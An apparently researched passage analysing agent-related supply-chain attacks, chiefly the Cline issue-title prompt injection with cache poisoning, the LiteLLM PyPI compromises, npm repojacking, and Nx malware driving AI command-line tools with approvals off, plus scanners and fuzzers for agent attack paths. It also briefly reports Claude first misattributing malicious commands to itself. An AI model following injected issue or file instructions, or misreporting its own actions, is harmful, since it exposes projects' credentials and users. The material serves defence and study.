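| 6 | Revoke the exposed token | Whoever managed Cline's npm account |

Anthropic also had some control, because the attack would have stopped at its first step if the model had refused the request. Refusal is a less dependable defence than the others, since an attacker can keep rewording the title.

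Limiting the agent to people with write access would have defeated the purpose of the job. Removing the shell would have made little difference to the job, because an agent can sort issues by reading files and posting comments. Building without the cache was the best option available to Cline. It would have slowed each release, probably by a few minutes, but it would have blocked any job from reaching the release through the cache, including jobs that nobody had thought to check.

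### Who had to act, and when

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, through GitHub's reporting form and by email. The table lists what happened next, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had to act next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw | Cline |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a developer and messages the chief executive | Cline |
| 28 January | An outsider opens an issue with instructions in its title | Cline |
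| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in an unusual way | Cline |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number | Cline |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the AI jobs within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens | Cline, to check the tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen tokens still work, and he forwards the message | Cline |
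| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old token | Nobody, as far as Cline knew |
| 17 February, 11:26 | An outsider publishes version 2.3.0 | Cline |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws 2.3.0 and revokes the token | Users who installed 2.3.0 |

Cline did not act for 39 days on a report that described the whole path. Its quick response on 9 February suggests that the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the fix. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

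Khan had a very different experience with Google. On 11 December 2025 he reported a similar cache vulnerability in a repository for Angular, Google's web framework, and Google disabled the faulty job the next day. Google runs a programme that pays for such reports, so someone there was already responsible for reading them.

The delay probably allowed the theft. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive of GitHub activity. The person who opened the issue had copied Cline's repository twelve minutes earlier. Five minutes after opening the issue, they closed it and changed its title to "user error". The original title closely followed Khan's test titles, which had been public since 2 January in Khan's test copy of the repository.

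Bargury concludes that the outsider was probably a bug hunter who found Khan's tests. This fits the evidence but doesn't prove that the same person published the package three weeks later. The attack script is missing, and nobody has shown that the token left the runner. The best sign that the theft succeeded is the run of failed nightly releases. Khan recognised a trace of Cacheract, his public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. When something goes wrong, Cacheract makes the clean-up step fail without any output.

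Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it. By then the triage job no longer existed. The attacker needed only a token that still worked, and Bargury's timeline suggests they had obtained it before Khan's article appeared.

### The token that stayed active

When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, somebody deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team then checked npm's token management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens. The exposed token, which did not appear there, may have belonged to a user account instead, since npm recorded a user account as the publisher of version 2.3.0.

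The dashboard would have looked the same whether or not the rotation had worked, so the team could not use it to confirm that this token had been revoked. The team can check reliably by keeping a copy of the old token until the end of the rotation, using it to send npm a harmless request that requires a login, and confirming that npm rejects the request. If nobody has a copy, the team can compare the exposed token's fingerprint with that of the token it deleted.

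The message of 10 February gave Cline a second chance and named npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Cline replied the next day that it had completed a "full rotation" and found no unauthorised releases. Its audit of releases was careful, but it could not show whether a token had been stolen, because a stolen token leaves no trace in the list of releases until someone uses it.

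### Eight hours on npm

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the version before it, plus one line that installed OpenClaw, the agent that runs on users' own computers. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release had two warning signs: a user account had published it instead of the usual automatic job, and it lacked the signed record of how the package was built. But the version appeared at 3:26 a.m. in California and stayed available for about eight hours.

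Likhith counts roughly 4,000 downloads. A report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, which gives

90,000 × 8 ÷ 168 ≈ 4,300

for an average eight hours. The bad version therefore spread at about the normal rate. Many of those downloads may have come from automated jobs. A company that waited two days before accepting any new version would have avoided it altogether.

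The official advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low, while Bargury thinks it should be as high as possible. The low rating is fair for what this package did, but it understates what the outsider could have done, because the same token could have published a program that steals passwords. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install and cites a critical flaw in it, but that flaw affected only versions from before 29 January, and the added line installed the latest version.

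### Where Cline and Khan differ

The two accounts agree on how the path worked, and Cline credits Khan's analysis. They differ mainly in what they include.

| Point | Cline | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that tokens still worked | Not in the post-mortem | Received on 10 February and forwarded the same day |
| When the theft happened | No date | Suspicious runs from 31 January to 3 February |
| OpenVSX token | Replaced successfully on 9 February | The anonymous sender said it still worked on 10 February |
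| Approval for production releases | Helped to reduce exposure | Nightly tokens could publish production versions |

The most serious omission from the post-mortem is the warning. Without it, a reader would think Cline had made one mistake and had no reason to suspect it before 17 February. In a private email to Khan that day, Cline admitted that he had been right to question the rotation.

The disagreement about OpenVSX is harder to settle. The sender may have been wrong or exaggerating. Snyk's timeline lists a second rotation on 11 February, which would fit either account. Cline found no unauthorised releases on OpenVSX.

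Khan has the better argument on approvals. A required approver can stop the production job, but an outsider with a token can publish from any computer without running that job.

The sources also disagree about when Cline adopted trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token that GitHub issues to one job. Cline lists this among its fixes, whereas Likhith says all its earlier legitimate releases already used it. Both may be partly right, because Cline says it now publishes to npm *only* this way. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also concludes that the outsider used a long-lived token to get around a trusted process. Trusted publishing adds little protection while long-lived tokens still work.

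### Which link each fix breaks

| Fix in Cline's post-mortem | Link it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI triage jobs, and give future ones read-only tasks without a shell | Issue title → command | Other jobs that run outsiders' code |
| Stop using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Cache → release job | Malicious packages that the release job downloads itself |
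| Revoke the old tokens | Stolen token → npm | Tokens stolen later |
| Publish to npm only with short-lived tokens | Stolen token → npm | Code that runs inside the release job |
| Test old credentials after replacing them | Unrevoked token → npm | Tokens that nobody knows about |
| Set deadlines for handling security reports (in progress) | None, but it shortens the time a known path stays open | Flaws that nobody reports |

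Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, but the post-mortem does not list this. Cline is reviewing all its automation credentials, which may cover it. Until the tokens are separate, anyone who takes over the nightly extension job can publish to every user of the production extension.

Short-lived tokens would have stopped the publication of 17 February, because the token had been stolen weeks earlier and would have expired. They might not have stopped an outsider from publishing directly from the nightly job. The attack tree needs another branch for that method, which attackers used against a different project in May 2026.

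### The same pattern in other repositories

Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). No AI agent was involved at the entry point. The attackers opened a pull request, and a job that measured package sizes ran the code in it. TanStack's maintainers had foreseen some of the danger, so they gave that job read-only permissions and used a separate job to post the results. SafeDep's analysis shows that the attackers got around this separation by poisoning a cache.

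Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) describes how the attackers' code took a short-lived publishing token from the runner's memory when TanStack's release job restored the cache. TanStack had no long-lived npm token to steal, but the attackers did not need one. Removing the cache from release jobs is therefore the more important of Cline's two fixes.

GitHub closed this link for all its users in June. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job can no longer write to the default branch's cache if an outsider can trigger it and it runs in that branch's context. Cline's old triage job, which ran on new issues, met both conditions, so it could not poison the release under the new rule. The change came more than two years after Khan's first article, and without it every project would have had to protect itself. Release jobs should still avoid the cache,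 because jobs triggered by a maintainer's push can write to it, and one of those might run a malicious package.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) has since described a path much like Cline's at OpenAI. It starts with prompt injection in the job that labels issues in the Codex repository, then continues through a sandbox escape and cache poisoning towards the Codex package on npm. This was research, not an attack on users. GitHub's new rule should block the cache poisoning step for any such job that runs when someone opens an issue.

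Other incidents share only part of the pattern:

- Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account calling itself an autonomous research agent attacked at least seven repositories. In Sharma's account, one of them ran Claude with the same open-to-anyone setting as Cline. The attacker replaced its CLAUDE.md with malicious instructions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them twice. The job also permitted only a few commands, so an obedient model could have done little.
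- Levi, in *GitLost*, showed that a public issue could make GitHub's own AI workflows reveal the contents of private repositories.
- In September, somebody posted hidden commands to 61 repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that these worked only where a job pasted the text straight into a shell script, without any language model.

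#### How common such jobs are

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 AI workflows for paths from an outsider's text to an agent or to a script that uses the agent's answer. Their program flagged 519, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, about 3.7 per cent of the total. Some of these flaws might only let a stranger choose the wrong label for an issue, not steal a project's publishing tokens.

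The study also suggests that Cline's silence was not unusual. The researchers reported 187 previously unknown flaws and had received 26 replies by the time they wrote the paper.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have become better at resisting instructions in issue text. The researchers tested agents from four providers in real GitHub repositories, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each. The worst attacks placed an instruction file in a pull request, and the agent loaded the file as if the project's owners had written it. Such attacks do not always work. Claude refused to follow such instructions in February, even though the attacker disguised the second set as ordinary review guidelines.

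Vendors' protections have gaps too. In jobs that outsiders can start, Anthropic hides secrets from Claude's shell commands, but Microsoft (2026) found that Claude's file-reading tool could still reach them. Anthropic fixed this in May, six days after Microsoft reported it. For AI workflows, Microsoft recommends a version of the lethal trifecta test that counts access to sensitive systems as well as secrets, and the ability to change things as well as to communicate externally. A team applying this test should count a cache shared with a release job as a sensitive system. Otherwise an agent with a shell and no secrets would pass, even though it could poison a release wherever the platform still let it write to the cache.

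#### Testing a pipeline

Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results with three simulated tests of agent security. Of 14 attacks that worked on real runners, one simulation missed ten and the other two missed all 14, because the simulations did not reproduce a runner's files and credentials. The ticket company should therefore test its pipeline on GitHub itself, in a copy of its repository with dummy tokens.

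Testing should be done in a private copy of the repository, since Khan's public copy probably showed the outsider how to attack Cline. A tester can open an issue whose title asks the agent to run a harmless command, and check whether the command ran. The tester should also have the triage job try to save a cache entry under a new key. GitHub should refuse and put a warning in the job's log. The tester can then have a trusted job save a marked file in the cache, under the key that the release job previously restored, and confirm that the file does not appear in the next release build.

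## A compromised dependency, LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers reached developers through LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program call more than 100 model services in the same way. Many of these developers had never chosen to install LiteLLM, whereas the people who received the unauthorised version of Cline had chosen to install Cline. Agent frameworks, libraries of ready-made parts for building agents, often install LiteLLM automatically. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

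On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the public Python Package Index (PyPI). The attackers needed neither prompt injection nor the separate flaw in LiteLLM's MCP support that let logged-in users run commands.

### How one engineer noticed

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, was the first to report the malware to PyPI, after it froze an engineer's Mac. Willison (2026) names the engineer as Callum McMahon. According to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the code editor Cursor had automatically started an MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using. Cursor launched it with uvx, which downloads a Python program with its dependencies and runs it. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded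 minutes earlier.

Version 1.82.8 included a .pth file. Python reads such files whenever it starts and can run code from them, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The file started another Python process to steal data. That process also read the file and started another, and McMahon's machine soon had about 11,000 processes. This repeated launching was a programming mistake by the attackers, and without it McMahon might not have noticed the malware.

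After restarting the Mac, McMahon asked Claude to investigate. Claude first insisted that the suspicious commands were its own, because Claude Code encodes some shell commands in a similar way. When he pressed it, Claude found the package in uvx's cache and reproduced the attack in an isolated container.

Warning other users was harder. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the repository owner's account closed the public issue about the malware as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts. A project's issue tracker is a poor place to look for warnings while an attacker may control it. PyPI has a separate button for reporting malware, and 13 people used it.

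### What the malware took

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was hidden in LiteLLM's proxy, a server through which companies route their requests to models. It ran only when a program loaded the proxy, so it didn't affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran whenever Python started.

Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. They also copied environment variables, where developers often keep the keys for an agent's model and tools. Version 1.82.8 encrypted the data it collected and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found a credential for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, it read all the secrets stored in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in it.

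Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that any computer or CI job that installed either version has had all its credentials stolen. Uninstalling LiteLLM does not secure credentials the attackers already have, so the affected company has to replace them.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11.

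PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Its report also places the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, after FutureSearch's 46-minute window had closed. The download counts also support PyPI's figure, since FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in its window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack.

The difference matters to a company searching its logs. LiteLLM sensibly tells users to check everything they installed up to 16:00. But the same page has a script that searches GitHub's CI logs for the malicious versions, and its default window ends at 12:44. A company that changed only the script's date could miss jobs from the last half hour.

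PyPI also used the downloads to estimate how many installations simply took the newest version. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, and the attack lasted 152 minutes:

- malicious downloads per minute: 119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 783
- share of normal traffic: 783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46 per cent

PyPI puts the figure at 40 to 50 per cent, so nearly half of all installations would accept whatever anyone with LiteLLM's publishing token had just uploaded.

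### Back from the victim to the build tool

Suppose the ticket company had built its support agent with CrewAI, an agent framework. CrewAI would be a direct dependency, because the company's developers put it on their list. LiteLLM would be an indirect dependency, because CrewAI brings it in. SOCRadar (2026), a security company, names CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix as packages that could bring in an unpinned LiteLLM. A developer could read all of the support agent's own code without finding the name LiteLLM.

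Before compromising LiteLLM, attackers compromised Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that LiteLLM's CI pipeline used to check software for known flaws. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer list three contributing faults in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning its version, all steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing releases. The malicious Trivy could therefore read the tokens when it ran. The attackers then uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline.

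- Trivy → LiteLLM's CI pipeline → publishing token → PyPI → CrewAI's requirements → support agent → the ticket company's credentials

Working backwards from the victim shows who could have broken each link:

| Link | Who chose it | What let the attack through | What would have stopped it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | The ticket company | It installed the newest compatible packages | A lock file, or a waiting period |
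| CrewAI | The ticket company | It accepted new versions of LiteLLM | An exact version of LiteLLM |
| LiteLLM | CrewAI's developers | The scanner could read the publishing token | A separate environment for publishing |
| Trivy | LiteLLM's developers | The pipeline fetched an unreviewed version | Pinning the scanner |

LiteLLM's developers could have protected everyone downstream by keeping the publishing token away from the scanner, Trivy. The ticket company had no control over that. It could not have found Trivy by examining its own dependencies, because a build tool is not listed in the finished package's requirements.

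Trivy had many other users, and later coverage has mixed up the two compromises. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK, which cautions that the estimate is a reconstruction and needs independent verification. SOCRadar found that 95 per cent of the affected organisations appeared in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Their data must have reached the attackers another way, most likely through Trivy. That leaves about 125 that first appeared afterwards.

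The same coverage mentions more than 430,000 CI pipelines, but this figure seems to count files, and one pipeline can produce many files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, another security company, found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen data, including 118,829 dumps from CI runners.

### Version ranges and lock files

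A package's author can specify which versions of a dependency it accepts. FutureSearch checked all 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly depend on LiteLLM:

| What the package accepted | Packages | Exposed on 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended before them | 74 | No |
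| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

About 88 per cent of the packages were exposed. The share of users exposed may differ, because a few popular packages account for much of the use. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

Not all 2,054 authors are at fault. Library authors leave the version range open on purpose, because nobody could install two frameworks together if each required a different exact version of LiteLLM. The developer of the final application is in a better position to choose exact versions.

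A lock file does this for the whole application. A tool works out one compatible set of packages, including indirect dependencies, and records each exact version with a hash of its file. Later installations fetch that set and fail if a file doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records versions but not hashes. In March, versions alone would have been enough, because the attackers uploaded new versions and didn't change the old files.

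If the ticket company had created its lock file before 24 March, the support agent would have kept its older version of LiteLLM throughout the attack, unless a developer had updated the lock file during those two and a half hours. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it also pins its dependencies.

FutureSearch notes that a lock file protects its owner's builds but not the people who install the owner's package. This probably applies to McMahon's MCP server too, because uvx installs a published program using the version ranges in the package's requirements and ignores any lock file in the author's repository. A company that locks every application's dependencies may still have unlocked MCP servers on its developers' laptops. It can prevent this by installing each server once from a lock file and having the agent start that copy.

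Developers still have to refresh lock files to get security fixes, and PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown" for this, in which the package installer ignores any version newer than, for example, three days. That would have been more than enough to avoid the LiteLLM attack, but it gives no protection against malware that nobody notices within the three days. McMahon discovered the LiteLLM malware only because he had no such delay. However, researchers also scan new uploads without installing them on their own laptops, so a cooldown does not rely entirely on less careful users to find malware. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which the update tools Dependabot and Renovate make by default.

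### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. It would have helped the ticket company find the malicious versions but not block them, because, unlike a lock file, it does not affect what an installer fetches. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, identifies the two versions in machine-readable form. The company could have compared the advisory with the bills of materials for all its applications in minutes and started replacing credentials the same afternoon.

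Without such a list, a company has to reconstruct what it installed. LiteLLM published its log-searching scripts for this purpose. The scripts also cover CI jobs that install LiteLLM for a test and then delete everything, which a bill of materials for a finished application may miss. A bill of materials for the support agent would also leave out the MCP servers on developers' laptops, so it would not have revealed McMahon's case. The ticket company therefore needs an inventory of its developers' tools as well as its products.

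### Signed provenance and the October attack

Signed provenance is a record of how a package was built, including the repository and automated job that built it, with a signature that others can check. On PyPI, a project gets it through Trusted Publishing, the system of short-lived tokens that Cline now uses on npm. According to FutureSearch's analysis, Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack.

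That is probably true of the attack as it happened, because LiteLLM would have had no long-lived PyPI token for the malicious Trivy to copy. But a short-lived token can still be stolen while a job is using it, as TanStack found in May, so the scanner also had to run separately from the publishing job.

Provenance would have helped users less in March. The malicious versions came from outside the pipeline and had no provenance. But LiteLLM was not yet using Trusted Publishing, so its genuine releases presumably had none either, and a release without it would not have seemed strange. PyPI says provenance can alert users to an unusual release, but this helps only users who check it.

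LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, began signing its Docker images and moved releases into a separate repository. On 21 October 2026 its own pipeline nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the path:

1. In May, somebody accidentally committed the master key for an internal agent platform to a public repository. The team removed the commit and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
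2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform, whose agents opened pull requests on GitHub. The attacker took the GitHub token that the agents used.
3. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. With it, the attacker ran jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.
4. The attacker switched off the protections on the release repository and pointed the release job at a repository of their own.
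5. They used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The fourth step relied on a name that was easy to misread. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the attacker's copy belonged to "Berri-AI" and the real one to "BerriAI". The fifth step should have been harder, because a release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

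Version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, and notes that these include downloads by mirrors and automated caches. The malware again used a .pth file, but this time it also collected logins for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and the proxy's whole database of model keys.

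Anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's pipeline had made it. Provenance identifies the job that built a package, but here the attacker controlled what the job was building. To detect the change, a user would have had to compare the package with the official source code for version 1.107.0, which was clean. LiteLLM had made this comparison for its older releases after the March attack. Few users could do it for every package, but a registry or a security company could do it for popular ones.

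Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, according to LiteLLM (2026). This leaves no signing key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker did not need to take the key out of the pipeline. A narrower GitHub token would have helped more, because the platform's agents only had to open pull requests, and a token limited to that could not have switched off the protections on releases. Lock files and cooldowns would have protected users in October just as in March.

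### Repository names on npm

Bloom Security, a company that monitors software installed by AI agents, found in 2026 that an attacker could abuse npm's version of Trusted Publishing without stealing a token. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) explains that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name, not its permanent ID.

Repojacking could therefore do more damage here than it does with skills. An attacker who took over the name of a trusted repository could publish a new version to npm, which everyone who uses the package would then receive:

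- abandoned name → attacker's repository → npm's trust in the name → new release → users

The release could also carry valid provenance, because it would come from a repository with the expected name. A user who checked only the name would approve it. npm could have detected the change of owner by comparing the permanent ID.

Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. Somebody could have taken over these packages, but the downloads came before any takeover, so neither number is a count of victims. Bloom also reports that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages, which shows that agents do come across them but not that this one was malicious.

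GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Until then, package maintainers could protect themselves by removing npm's trust in any repository name they had given up. Users had to rely on lock files and cooldowns.

Bloom's measurements suggest that such flaws matter more now because agents install so many packages, about 70 a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but even a much lower figure would be more than a developer is likely to review. For its lock files to protect it, the ticket company has to stop agents from adding packages outside them, for example by letting agents install only from an internal registry that applies the cooldown.

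### Agents as search tools in the Nx attack

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. When a victim installed one, a script looked for AI command-line tools already on the machine, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It ran these agents with their approval prompts switched off and told them to find files that might contain secrets. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

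- Nx package → installation script → the victim's own agent → files with secrets → public repository

The script already ran with the developer's permissions, so it could have searched the disk without an agent. The March version of the LiteLLM malware did so using a list of likely locations. An agent saves the attacker from writing that list, and it may recognise a secret in a file with an unusual name. A scanner looking for code that opens password files may also miss a request written in English. But the attacker needs the model to comply, and current models are more likely to refuse than those of 2025.

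A lock file from before the attack would have kept the malicious Nx versions out, and turning off installation scripts would have stopped this malware from running. Some agents also let a company forbid the option that switches off approvals, which is worth doing because a program can select that option as easily as a person can. Forbidding it would not protect the files from malware that searches for them without using an agent, so the ticket company also has to keep fewer secrets on its laptops.

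## Programs that trace attack paths

Finding EchoLeak took researchers about three months of work on one product, and a developer's computer may receive hundreds of new packages in a month. Nobody can trace all the resulting attack paths by hand, so security engineers also use programs that search for them.

### Taint tracking and the gap at the model

Most of these programs build on taint tracking. An analyst lists the sources, where outside data enters, and the sinks, which are operations that can do harm, such as running a command. The program marks data from a source as tainted and passes the mark on whenever a line of code copies the data or computes something from it. If tainted data reaches a sink without going through a check that makes it safe, the program reports the path.

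Suppose the ticket company's website pastes a customer's name into a database query. The first path below shows this flaw, and the second shows the support agent:

- name field → variable → query text → database
- customer's email → model → choice of tool → database

Every arrow in the first path is a line of code that the program can follow. In the second, no code connects the email with the choice of tool, because the model makes that choice. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to handle this. The program can stop at the model and miss every attack that goes through it, or it can assume that everything the model reads affects everything it writes, which produces false warnings.

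*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. It covers 353 pairs of an input and a sink, and in 110 of them an attacker's text could get through the model to the sink. A program that treats every pair as reachable would find all 110 paths but also raise 243 false alarms. Judging from the code, GPT-5.5 found about 43 of the paths and raised about 19 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a program that misses about 67 of 110 paths can't show that an agent is safe.

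Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways in which outside text can affect an agent's later actions:

- The agent rewrites the text. A web page tells it to include a confidential patient note in a memo, in different words, so a search for matching phrases finds nothing.
- The text changes a decision. A search result claims that company rules require sending all results to an outside address first, and the agent calls a different tool.
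- The agent stores the text and uses it days later, when a tracker that covers only one session has lost the mark.

Their program, NeuroTaint, checks an agent's log after a run. It compares meanings to catch rewritten text and saves its marks along with the agent's memory. To test whether suspicious text influenced a decision, it replaces the text with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios, 92.1 per cent of its warnings were correct and it found 93.5 per cent of the real paths. The researchers built the scenarios around the same three kinds of flow, which favours their program. The second kind may also be easier to catch in their example than in practice, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the agent's call.

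Xu and colleagues look inside the model instead. Their program measures attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. In model calls from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories, 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs did not affect the output. When the researchers set the program to miss about 1 per cent of the real flows from input to output, it removed between 44 and 66 per cent of the false ones. That 1 per cent is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration. An attacker can look for unusual calls, where the miss rate may be higher.

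### A repository scanner

TITO is an open-source scanner that looks for an agent's parts in a repository's code. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, explain how they combined it with the seven-layer framework that Huang also applied to OpenClaw. A scan has four steps:

1. TITO lists the assets, such as databases, secrets and network connections, and the data flows between them.
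2. It looks for code typical of agents, including calls to a model, lists of tools and stores of memory.
3. It assigns these parts to MAESTRO's layers and classifies the threats with an extended version of STRIDE.
4. It joins related threats into attack paths.

Leath and Huang ran TITO on a sample agent that could run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. The most useful result was a path from the user's message through the model to all of these tools, with no permission check. An ordinary code scanner would have flagged the command that runs a shell, but not that a stranger's text could determine what it runs.

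The sample's main critical finding is less convincing. TITO reported that the agent's OpenAI key goes from its settings into the header of a request to an outside address. A program must send its key this way to use OpenAI's models, so this is an ordinary login if the address is OpenAI's own. Leath and Huang treat it as a leak, and they give no rate of false findings for this or any other agent.

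They also write that every agent with access to tools has critical findings. A pipeline that rejected any code with a critical finding would reject every change to such an agent, so TITO has a mode that compares a pull request with the existing code and reports only new threats. If a developer at the ticket company gives the support agent a refund tool, the report shows which paths now lead to refunds while the developer still remembers the change. This is probably the best reason to use such a scanner, even if many of its severity ratings are wrong.

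### Fuzzers that write prompts

Finding a path in the code doesn't prove that a prompt can make an agent take it. LLMSmith, an earlier scanner that reads only code, found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms in a test on 20 open-source agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same agents to see which flaws were real, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (USENIX Security 2025).

Their program, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, which means that it runs another program with many inputs and keeps changing the most promising ones. Traditional fuzzers alter inputs more or less at random, which would turn a request to an agent into nonsense. AgentFuzz uses a language model to write sensible requests:

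1. It finds a dangerous call in the code and traces backwards to the tool that contains it.
2. The language model reads the names of the tool and its functions, and writes a request that should make the agent use it.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent and records which functions it used.
4. It scores the requests and changes the best one. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the path, a solver works out what text would satisfy the condition.
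5. It inserts a harmless test value and checks that the value reaches the dangerous call.

With the published settings, the score is

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 ÷ x − P

where S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target. The distance in the code from there to the dangerous call is x, and P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the same request or path. The distance can add at most 0.5 to the score, as much as a single point of the rating, so the rating does most of the work. Without it, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34.

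The researchers could exploit all 34 flaws, although for 14 they first had to get around the model's refusals or the developer's instructions. Model use cost at most $6.90 per agent.

Liu and colleagues give a recall of 97 per cent, but they measured it against the 35 flaws they had confirmed with AgentFuzz and LLMSmith. They also checked 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. If that rate holds for the remaining calls, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws:

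- missed flaws: (828 − 34) × 1 ÷ 83 ≈ 10
- recall: 34 ÷ (34 + 10) ≈ 77 per cent

One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but it makes 97 per cent look optimistic. In the flaw that AgentFuzz missed, the agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only in a second exchange.

ChainFuzzer looks for this kind of delayed path. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, start from a dangerous tool and work backwards through other tools that could supply its input, directly or through a saved file. One typical chain is:

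- web search → download → save to a file → run the file

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 20 agents | 20 agents, including OpenClaw |
| Starting points | 828 dangerous calls | 199 tools with dangerous calls |
| Confirmed flaws | 34, in 14 agents | 365, in 19 agents |
| Time | 69 CPU hours | 68 hours |
| Tokens per agent | 0.69 million | 6.04 million |

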